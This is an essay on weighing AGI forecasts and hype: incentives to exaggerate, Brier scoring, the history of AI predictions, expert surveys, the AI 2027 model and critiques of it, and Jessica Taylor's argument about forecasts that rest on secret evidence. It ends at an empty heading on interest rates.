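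In December 2025 Marcus said that large language models weren't delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Nine months later he was impressed by Astra. He could reply that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had campaigned for, so its success supports his criticism of ordinary language models. But that reply would make his prediction very difficult to test, because nobody had agreed how far a language model could change before it stopped counting as one, or what would count as a revolution.

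Quattrociocchi and his co-authors played down the first AI proofs of Erdős problems. They cited Tao's view that the models had mostly searched for and recombined known techniques, and added that some of the problems had stayed unsolved because few people had worked on them. This was a reasonable reading of those early proofs. The Navier–Stokes result in September was evidence against treating it as the limit of what AI could do in mathematics, because that problem carried a million-dollar prize and mathematicians had not neglected it.

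### Who gains from exaggeration

Different groups benefit from different exaggerations:

| Who | What they may exaggerate | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | What AI can do, or how near AGI is | Investment, customers and staff |
| Safety organisations | How likely or how near a catastrophe is | Donations and political influence |
| Academics | The importance or danger of what they study | Grants and press coverage |
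| Critics | AI's failures, or its developers' dishonesty | Readers, book sales and invitations to speak |
| Journalists | Whichever version is more dramatic | A larger audience |

Walsh thought that AGI mattered to OpenAI because the company had to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Huang's financial interest is even more obvious. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and his post about AGI mentioned that another 400,000 chips would soon be in use. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra and was itself raising about $3 billion. Even so, Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next day of trading, Roytburg reported.

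Academics have a long record of hype. Nerlich (2012) quoted a complaint that the media prefer to cover alarmist studies, and suggested that research councils might also prefer to fund hyped ones. In genetics, according to Caulfield, scientists first promised a revolution in gene therapy, then one based on genes that predict disease, and then one in personalised medicine. Each new promise came as people realised the last would not come true.

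Critics have interests too. Marcus complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts, but not sceptics, an early look at Astra. He called this a sound marketing strategy. He had a stake too, since he saw Astra's methods as a vindication of his nearly decade-long campaign. Hanna and Bender ended their essay by recommending their own book about AI hype.

Journalists can exaggerate in either direction, and TNW may have overcorrected after repeating the misleading comparison between Astra and Sol. It reported that OpenAI had changed several published test results after Astra's launch, mostly in one direction. But only two of the changes it listed favoured Astra, and OpenAI later reversed one completely and the other in part. The rest raised the scores of Sol or of Anthropic's models.

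An incentive to make a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model meets some definition of AGI. A disinterested expert has a 90% chance of saying it does if that is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. If the expert says so, your estimate should rise to 50%. An executive with chips to sell also has a 90% chance of saying so if it is true, but a 60% chance if it is false. The executive's claim should raise your estimate only to about 14%, but it gives you no reason to go below 10%.

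For the same reason, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by admitting that Astra was harder to monitor, so the admission is more believable than its praise for the model. Even then, the best response is to look at the evidence if it is available. Huang stands to gain if people believe that AGI has arrived, and Marcus if they believe that it hasn't, so having a motive can't be enough to make a claim false.

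## Timeline claims against the record

When Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, sceptics could answer him the same day by naming things Astra couldn't do. A prediction that AGI will arrive in 2030 is harder to answer because there is nothing to examine yet. The fairest test is to wait, which works only if the forecaster stated the event, date and probability clearly enough for others to score the forecast.

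Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the well-known AI 2027 scenario, has made a forecast that comes close to this standard. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately forecast when AI will actually do half of those jobs, which he thought could easily come ten years later, so counting unemployed office workers in 2034 would not test his AGI forecast. Testing it would still require an agreed way to judge whether AI is "intelligent enough" for a job it isn't yet doing.

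Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade a probability after the forecast's date has passed. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The result of one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a careful forecaster who says 90% should still be wrong one time in ten. Someone who forecasts AGI may have only one result to check in a lifetime, while a weather forecaster has hundreds a year. The AGI forecaster's shorter-range forecasts about AI are therefore especially useful for judging their skill.

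### Seven years without AGI

Suppose that in 2019 Ana gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, Ben gave it 10%, and both thought the chance was the same every year. Ana's forecast then implies a chance of about 6.7% a year, because a 93.3% chance of no AGI each year leaves a 50% chance of none after ten years. Ben's implies about 1% a year.

Now suppose that seven years pass without AGI, by a definition they both accept. The probability of this was 0.5^0.7, or about 0.62, under Ana's forecast and 0.9^0.7, or about 0.93, under Ben's. The evidence therefore favours Ben, but only by about 1.5 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally in 2019 should now give Ben a 60% chance of being right. It would take about 39 years without AGI for the evidence to favour Ben by 10 to 1.

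If AGI had arrived during those seven years, the evidence would have been much stronger. It would have favoured Ana by more than 5 to 1, because she gave AGI a 38% chance of arriving in that period and Ben gave it 7%. Each year without AGI also counts more against forecasters who were more confident it would arrive. Someone who had given AGI a 95% chance by 2026 would now be behind Ben by almost 19 to 1.

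A forecast date for AGI can keep moving later even if the forecaster isn't exaggerating, though people often treat this as a sign of exaggeration. Ana, for example, gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, so she always puts even odds on it arriving within the next ten years. Her 50% date has moved from 2029 when she started to 2036 now, although she has not changed her mind. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, makes the similar point in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will come look the same after time has passed.

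A predicted date that keeps moving back is more suspicious if the forecaster sounded sure of the earlier dates. Between 1997 and 2005, Bill Gates publicly predicted that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015, though not in that order. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls this list with some embarrassment, because he worked on speech recognition and made the same kind of promise. The technology eventually arrived, but it took decades and a completely different method.

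### Simon, Minsky and Good

The founders of AI made some of the best-known failed predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his wording. Simon (1998) wrote in an email that he and his colleague Allen Newell had made four predictions at a meeting of operations researchers and published them the next year.

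An IBM computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. No computer had met his standard for theorems by 1967 either. His prediction that a computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable is harder to assess, because a "competent judge" had already told him that one computer's music was interesting. Still, Simon deserves credit for making the chess prediction definite enough that everyone could see it had failed.

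Other famous predictions look different in context. Muehlhauser (2016) found many of the originals for Open Philanthropy, an American funder. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser noted that Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and some kinds of problem-solving and service, so he may not have meant human-level AI. This is only a partial defence, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do them all, and in 1980 machines could not.

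Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, he was wrong. But the quotation critics like best should not count against him. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which he denied having said. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and described robot feats that its supposed witnesses said never happened.

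The mathematician I. J. Good's predictions are a clearer case of a receding date. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. In the eight years between these predictions, his date slipped by 16 years, twice as fast as Ana's would have.

It would be unfair to judge the whole field by a few famous optimists. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. Most were therefore more cautious than Simon, but the first two groups, 59% in total, still expected it by 2022, which was too early by most definitions.

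### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tried to study such predictions systematically. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% probability. When someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used the date unchanged. These choices affect the results, because a person who says that AI will come "within" a century may expect it quite soon, but the midpoint of that range is 50 years away.

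Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between experts' predictions were common. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and in 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They concluded that experts had no special skill at predicting AI. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, because only 12 of 55 forecasters gave a date within five years of their own expected death.

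The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", meaning roughly that the forecaster relied on expert intuition instead of giving an argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

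When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The numbers were small, and a difference between groups doesn't show which was more accurate. But the paper no longer supports the claim that experts and laypeople predict the same dates.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like their whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably shared the same faults. But as AI Impacts pointed out, only short-range predictions have had time to fail. If one person in 2000 predicted AI by 2010 and another by 2040, only the first could be proved wrong by 2012. The failed predictions will therefore be mostly short-range, whatever the quality of the rest.

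AI Impacts also removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the collection and added some missing predictions, which left 65. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who chose to make public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. The comparison is rough, and about half the surveys showed no clear gap. But an overall gap is what one would expect if people with exciting forecasts are keener to announce them. Someone who follows AI through the news will mostly hear from those people.

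### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts has also surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results:

| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
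|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Over eight years, the predicted year came 19 years closer instead of receding. The largest jump was between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT came out. If the latest answer is right, the researchers of 2016 were far too cautious. But nobody can check either answer yet, and researchers can overreact to an impressive product as well as ignore one.

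Their answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2024 survey, the 50% year for the automation of all occupations was 2098. That date and the one for machines that do every task better and more cheaply are 56 years apart, even though such machines could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this sensitivity to framing among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to take part.

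Secrecy may bias the 2024 survey in the other direction. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at AI conferences in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. Its researchers suspect that the sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at those conferences. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. A sample with more company staff might therefore have given an earlier date, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

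The recent shift in forecasts looks less dramatic next to older surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found a median 50% date between 2040 and 2050. The latest AI Impacts survey's date of 2042 is in the same range, though Müller and Bostrom asked different people about an easier milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave later dates. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median date was 2047 among its superforecasters and 2050 among its experts. The panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet than the AI Impacts survey's "high-level machine intelligence", so one would expect its dates to be earlier than the survey's. Either the panelists were more cautious to begin with, or the more detailed question made them more cautious.

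By contrast, 22.3% of the 103 researchers who answered an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported. Yet 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so quite a few must expect that breakthrough soon. Cybernews asked about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than matching people at every task, and 103 people is a small sample.

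People who answer surveys lose nothing if they are wrong, unlike investors, whose bets move market prices. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, does score them for accuracy. In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, its forecasters' median date for "weakly general AI" was around 2026. By July 2026 that median had moved to August 2028, and the median for a more demanding "first general AI system" was October 2032.

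The later date for weakly general AI may reflect the forecast's criteria rather than these forecasters' disappointment with AI. A single system has to do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of understanding pronouns, learn an old Atari game, and pass a conversation test modelled on a contest that no longer runs. Some forecasters may doubt that anyone will soon put one system through all of these tests. Fixed criteria prevent arguments afterwards, but they can tie a forecast to details that nobody cares about any more.

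### Scoring the companies' forecasts

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has given several dates for when AI will surpass people. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably come the next year, and within two years. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

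The 2020 and 2024 deadlines have passed, and both forecasts failed on any ordinary reading. Even the executives who called Astra AGI in September 2026 did not show that it was smarter than the smartest person at everything. If "probably" meant 70%, Musk's forecast for 2025 had a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. His latest deadline is still open, but Ana's excuse doesn't apply to him because his dates have moved later as they came due and he stated them with much more confidence than she did.

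Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower claim in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant, but as a forecast about programmers in general, it had failed by a wide margin when the six months ended in September 2025. That autumn, Amodei said it had come true within Anthropic. Yet in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put Claude's share of the code the company merged in May 2026 at more than 80%. If the two figures measure the same thing, even Anthropic may have been short of 90% eight months after the deadline.

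Amodei was still right about the direction. Anthropic reported that Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and few people outside the industry expected it to rise so fast. A forecast of "most of the code at leading AI companies within eighteen months" would have scored very well. Amodei was wrong about the speed and did not specify whose code he meant.

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI's goal was to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that the company might fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. By "intern" it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

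OpenAI chose that definition and made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That doesn't disprove the claim, since human interns need help too. But outsiders can confirm only that the company says it met its goal on time. The 2028 goal will be much easier to assess if OpenAI announces now what the automated researcher must do and who will check.

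### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but readers often took it as the date by which the co-authors thought it more likely than not. His median had moved to 2028 while he was working on the project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The median can be later than the most likely year because the years after that one can together hold more than half of the probability.

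Part of the forecast relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The co-authors estimated what time horizon a superhuman AI programmer would need and how soon models would reach it, then allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

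A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code behind this forecast and found the model badly justified. Its programmers had fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every simulation, although METR's estimate was uncertain. They had also done little to check the model against past data, and their description of it did not always match the code.

The most serious objection concerned the shape of the curve. The co-authors gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes the same time, and about 40% to a faster one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that about four. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 50 months in total (5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts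 at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. On this curve, the data on current models hardly affect the forecast. titotal showed that another faster-than-exponential curve fitted the same data closely but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

The co-authors expected the doublings to speed up because an AI that can already manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one hour to two might take many. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish the 10%. Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, checked titotal's article before publication. He accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but disagreed about the method as a whole. Others defended the model as a way to make the team's own judgments explicit. On that view, it helps locate disagreements but gives no independent support to the date.

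The team conceded more in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what horizon would amount to full automation and people strongly disagreed about whether the trend would speed up. These weaknesses were close to the ones titotal had objected to.

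Kokotajlo's own dates have moved in both directions:

| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | His median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | AI rapidly improves itself | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improves itself | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Around the end of 2028 |
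| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

In January 2026 tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported that the AI apocalypse had been postponed, after Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Three months later Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the date forward again, because METR's measurements were rising faster and Anthropic's latest model had impressed them. Someone who only wanted to sound exciting would not have postponed the date in 2025. But the dates shifted by more than a year within a few months, so none of them deserves much confidence.

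The team also graded its scenario against events. It first estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a change that takes a year in the story takes about 18 months in reality. The team was grading its own work, but it had published its predictions in advance, in more detail than most forecasters do, so critics could check the grades.

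By November the team thought AI was speeding up AI progress more than their scenario had projected for that point. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which the scenario had not reached until five months later. All of the team's forecasters now expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

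METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, so the five-month lead is far from certain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were reacting late to things the companies had been saying for months. This disagreement should be unusually easy to score, because the date is only a year away.

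### Forecasters who expected too little

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which gives the experts a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, worse than Musk's. In 2026 the Institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

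The same experts' AGI dates should probably move somewhat earlier, since people who have been surprised several times in the same direction should expect it to happen again. How far the dates should move depends on how closely these tests resemble the work AGI would have to do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that can be scored, usually automatically. METR's software tasks, for example, are relatively tidy and come with clear instructions. A programmer in an ordinary company has to find out what the customer wants, and may not learn for weeks whether the answer was right. Jobs also combine many tasks. If an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step of a ten-step project, it will complete all ten without a mistake only about 11% of the time, assuming it can't notice and correct its errors. An AI could therefore do very well on tests of single steps long before it could do the whole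 job unsupervised.

People can accept the same measurements and still disagree about what they imply. In the original AI 2027 model, Lifland thought a superhuman programmer would need a time horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought a month and a half would be enough. These thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or a little over six doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the higher threshold adds about two years to the forecast, and they can't learn which threshold is right from further progress along METR's curve.

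## Timeline claims that rest on undisclosed evidence

titotal could find faults in the AI 2027 model because its programmers had published the code. A forecaster who keeps the reasons for a date secret avoids that kind of criticism. If the reasons would help someone build AGI, keeping them secret may be responsible, but a forecaster with no good reasons could give the same excuse.

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), published an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an organisation, which she didn't name, that claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of the reasons for believing this were secret, and that revealing them would help people build AGI even sooner. A colleague of hers called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought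 his explanation was the most likely one.

### Taylor's argument

Her argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can't refute reasons they aren't allowed to see.
2. People who say AGI is near attract more money.
3. People have exaggerated a rival's lead before, to win support for their own work.
4. AI researchers discourage the critics who might correct an exaggeration.

Outsiders can check whether a forecast came true even when the reasons for it are secret. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2039, the organisation's forecast will have failed, whatever its reasons were. But that result will come too late to help someone who had to decide in 2019 whether to give the organisation money.

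Taylor's example of a profitable prediction was the Human Brain Project. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years, and the European Union later chose his project for one of its largest research grants. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the project in 2014, which they could do only because Markram's plans were public.

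### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

Taylor's first precedent for an exaggerated rival was the "missile gap". In the late 1950s US Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, but he didn't publish them. In this case the secret evidence supported the sceptics, and keeping it secret helped the exaggeration survive.

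Her other precedent was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort begun in 1982 to build computers that could reason, at a cost of about $400 million. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the US Defense Department started a large programme on intelligent machines. The Japanese project missed many of its goals. In 1992 The New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat to get more government funding for their own research. Japan had announced its goals openly, so people can exaggerate a rival's strength even without much secrecy.

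These cases show that exaggerating a rival's strength can benefit those who do it, but not that fears of a rival are usually exaggerated. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Taylor had heard people argue that a careful group must build AGI first, because DeepMind or China would otherwise build it carelessly, and that the group must discuss its strategy in private. She was right to ask for evidence about the rivals, but no one can infer from the missile gap how far ahead they are.

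### Dreyfus and Marcus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of his time would not lead to human-level intelligence. He taught at MIT and recalled that colleagues working on AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early conversation program, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him because he thought shunning him was no way to treat a person. A chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, which pleased his opponents, but Simon's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years still failed.

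Taylor's modern example was Gary Marcus. In 2018 Marcus pointed out on Twitter that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), now wanted to extend it to reasoning and causality, as Marcus had recommended since 2012. Several researchers, including Zachary Lipton, replied critically. Taylor took them to be attacking a critic for saying something they knew was true.

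Lipton answered that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. He was friendly with Marcus and considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor apologised and added a note. The exchange now looks more like an argument about who deserved credit for an idea, so it is poor evidence that the field was silencing sceptics in 2018. The treatment of Dreyfus is much better evidence, but it happened half a century earlier.

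### What Taylor did not claim, and the replies

Taylor qualified her claims. She accepted that deep learning was a major advance and might change the world substantially within 20 years. She wasn't certain that AGI would take longer than that, and she thought AGI would matter enormously in the long run. She considered it possible, though unlikely, that some researchers had private evidence. She wanted technical experts to keep judging technical arguments on their merits. She also thought most people who exaggerated weren't consciously lying, and that many were sincerely confused.

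The blogger Scott Alexander objected that "scam" was the wrong word for people who honestly report biased reasoning. He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everyone else. Taylor replied that a fraud can work without anyone being fully conscious of it. Alexander's argument was stronger, because a listener who hears "scam" will look for a liar and may trust the forecast again after finding that the forecaster is sincere, even though a sincere forecaster can be just as wrong.

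Alexander also thought that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards distant dates. If so, Taylor's examples should not change anyone's mind, because people could find similar examples whichever way the field was biased. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written that essay without lying, and that courts hear both sides because one case may be stronger.

Another commenter supplied material for the opposing essay, writing that many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field failed to keep its promises, and considered distant dates more scientific. The commenter also listed statements by Bengio, LeCun and others that AGI was far away. So researchers had reasons to err in both directions, and Taylor's argument holds only if the pressure towards early dates is stronger. AI Impacts found that public statements gave earlier dates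 than surveys, which gives her some support, although people with exciting forecasts may just be more willing to speak publicly.

Six years later, a commenter who had discussed the essay in 2019 returned to it and admitted to having badly underestimated AI's practical effects. The commenter wrote that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated it. That is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast because of who gains from it, but it doesn't show that anyone in 2019 had good secret evidence. Much of the later progress came from making language models larger, and OpenAI published its early results on this in 2020, so a forecaster could have been right by relying on public information or by luck.

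### How far a secret should move a listener

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an organisation has strong private evidence that AGI is near, and the organisation then says it has such evidence. If an organisation with the evidence is twice as likely to say this as one without it, the odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, and your estimate should rise to about 18%.

An announcement that rests on undisclosed evidence changes the chance of AGI less than it changes the chance that the evidence exists. Suppose you would give AGI a 60% chance within 20 years if the evidence exists and 15% if it doesn't. If the announcement raises your estimate that the evidence exists from 10% to about 18%, your overall estimate for AGI rises from 19.5% to about 23%. Such an announcement deserves some attention, but it isn't enough reason to change careers.

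The result depends heavily on how often organisations make such claims without good evidence. If those with evidence were ten times as likely to speak as those without, your estimate of 10% should rise to 53%. Taylor's premises about money and rivals suggest that many would speak without evidence, in which case the announcement should barely change your estimate. The announcement could even lower your estimate, because an organisation that really feared speeding up AGI might not want rivals to know that it had a secret, just as Szilard did not publicise his measurements of graphite. If organisations with evidence were only half as likely to speak as those without, your estimate should fall to about 5%.

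A second organisation making the same claim would raise the 18% to 31%, but only if it reached its view independently. People who work on AI in the same city often hear the same rumours.

### MIRI's secret research

Vaniver, who worked at MIRI but was commenting in a personal capacity, replied to Taylor that explaining a forecast can do harm. If a researcher expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together, publishing that reason tells readers which techniques to combine. He thought physicists had been sensible to keep quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible, for the same reason. Another commenter added that distrusting everyone who keeps such a secret punishes honest researchers for knowing something dangerous.

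Vaniver also thought that listeners misunderstand some forecasters. Just as someone with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease should see a doctor, someone who gives AGI a modest chance of arriving within ten years may sensibly spend most of their time preparing for it. Others may then assume that this person thinks AGI is likely in that time.

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He worried that some of the work might help people build more capable AI. He also wanted researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea would be safe to publish. The policy covered research results in general, not only reasons for expecting AGI soon.

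In its update for 2020, MIRI said that the research it had been pursuing under this policy had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI deserves credit for admitting this, since outsiders could not have discovered the failure themselves. The research was meant to make AI understandable and safe, not to predict when AGI would arrive, so its failure doesn't show that MIRI was wrong about timelines. But donors had supported the work for years without being able to judge how it was going.

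Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and published an account of her time there in 2021. She wrote that people had tried hard to convince her that AGI was coming soon and that she endangered the world by discussing AI openly, even in the abstract. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another about their projects, in case someone had to reveal that a project was secret. Many replies concerned a different part of her account, about her distress during those years. Alexander thought people outside MIRI had more to do with that distress than she had suggested, and Taylor disputed this.

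One former employee's recollections can't establish how everyone at MIRI reached their views, but if her description of the secrecy is accurate, some insiders were also taking the evidence on trust. An outsider who hears that twenty people at an institute expect AGI soon might count that as twenty independent opinions, even if only two or three have seen the evidence.

### Checking a claim without publishing the reasons

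A commenter on Taylor's essay suggested that forecasters could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much depends on reasons they won't share. Suppose an organisation gives AGI a 50% chance by some date and says it would give 30% without its secret evidence. The evidence has raised its odds by a factor of about 2.3. A listener who started at 10% and fully trusted the organisation's judgement could apply the same factor and reach about 21%. This is far better than adopting the organisation's 50%, which would also mean adopting its views on all the public evidence.

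Even a probability given without evidence can reveal something. Another commenter gave the example of the American Space Shuttle, whose official justification was that it would save money. The figures didn't support this, so the Soviets inferred that it must have a secret purpose and built their own shuttle. If a respected laboratory suddenly doubled its probability of AGI, its rivals might start looking for the reason.

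Forecasters can also publish a prediction in a hidden form and reveal it later. Robert Hooke did this with his law of springs, which he published as an anagram in 1676 and solved for readers two years later. The modern method uses a hash function, which converts any text into a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the text. The forecaster writes down the prediction and its reasons, adds random characters so that outsiders can't find the text by guessing, and publishes the resulting code. When the forecaster later releases the full text, anyone can run the same function on it to confirm that nobody has altered it.

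A dishonest forecaster could seal ten different dates for AGI and open only the one that turned out right. To prevent this, forecasters would have to announce how many predictions they had sealed and open all of them on a fixed day. Listeners also can't examine a sealed prediction until then, so sealing works best for events a few months away. A company that had repeatedly sealed accurate predictions about its rivals' next models would deserve more trust when it made a longer-range forecast.

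Bets test whether forecasters believe what they say. The winner of a normal bet on AGI may be dead or too rich to care about the money. To avoid this problem, the economist Bryan Caplan, who was the sceptic, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 upfront in 2017, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Such a small sum is weak evidence of sincerity, and even a large bet would not show that the believer had good reasons. Employees with secret evidence may also be unable to bet without breaking their contracts.

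### Interest rates

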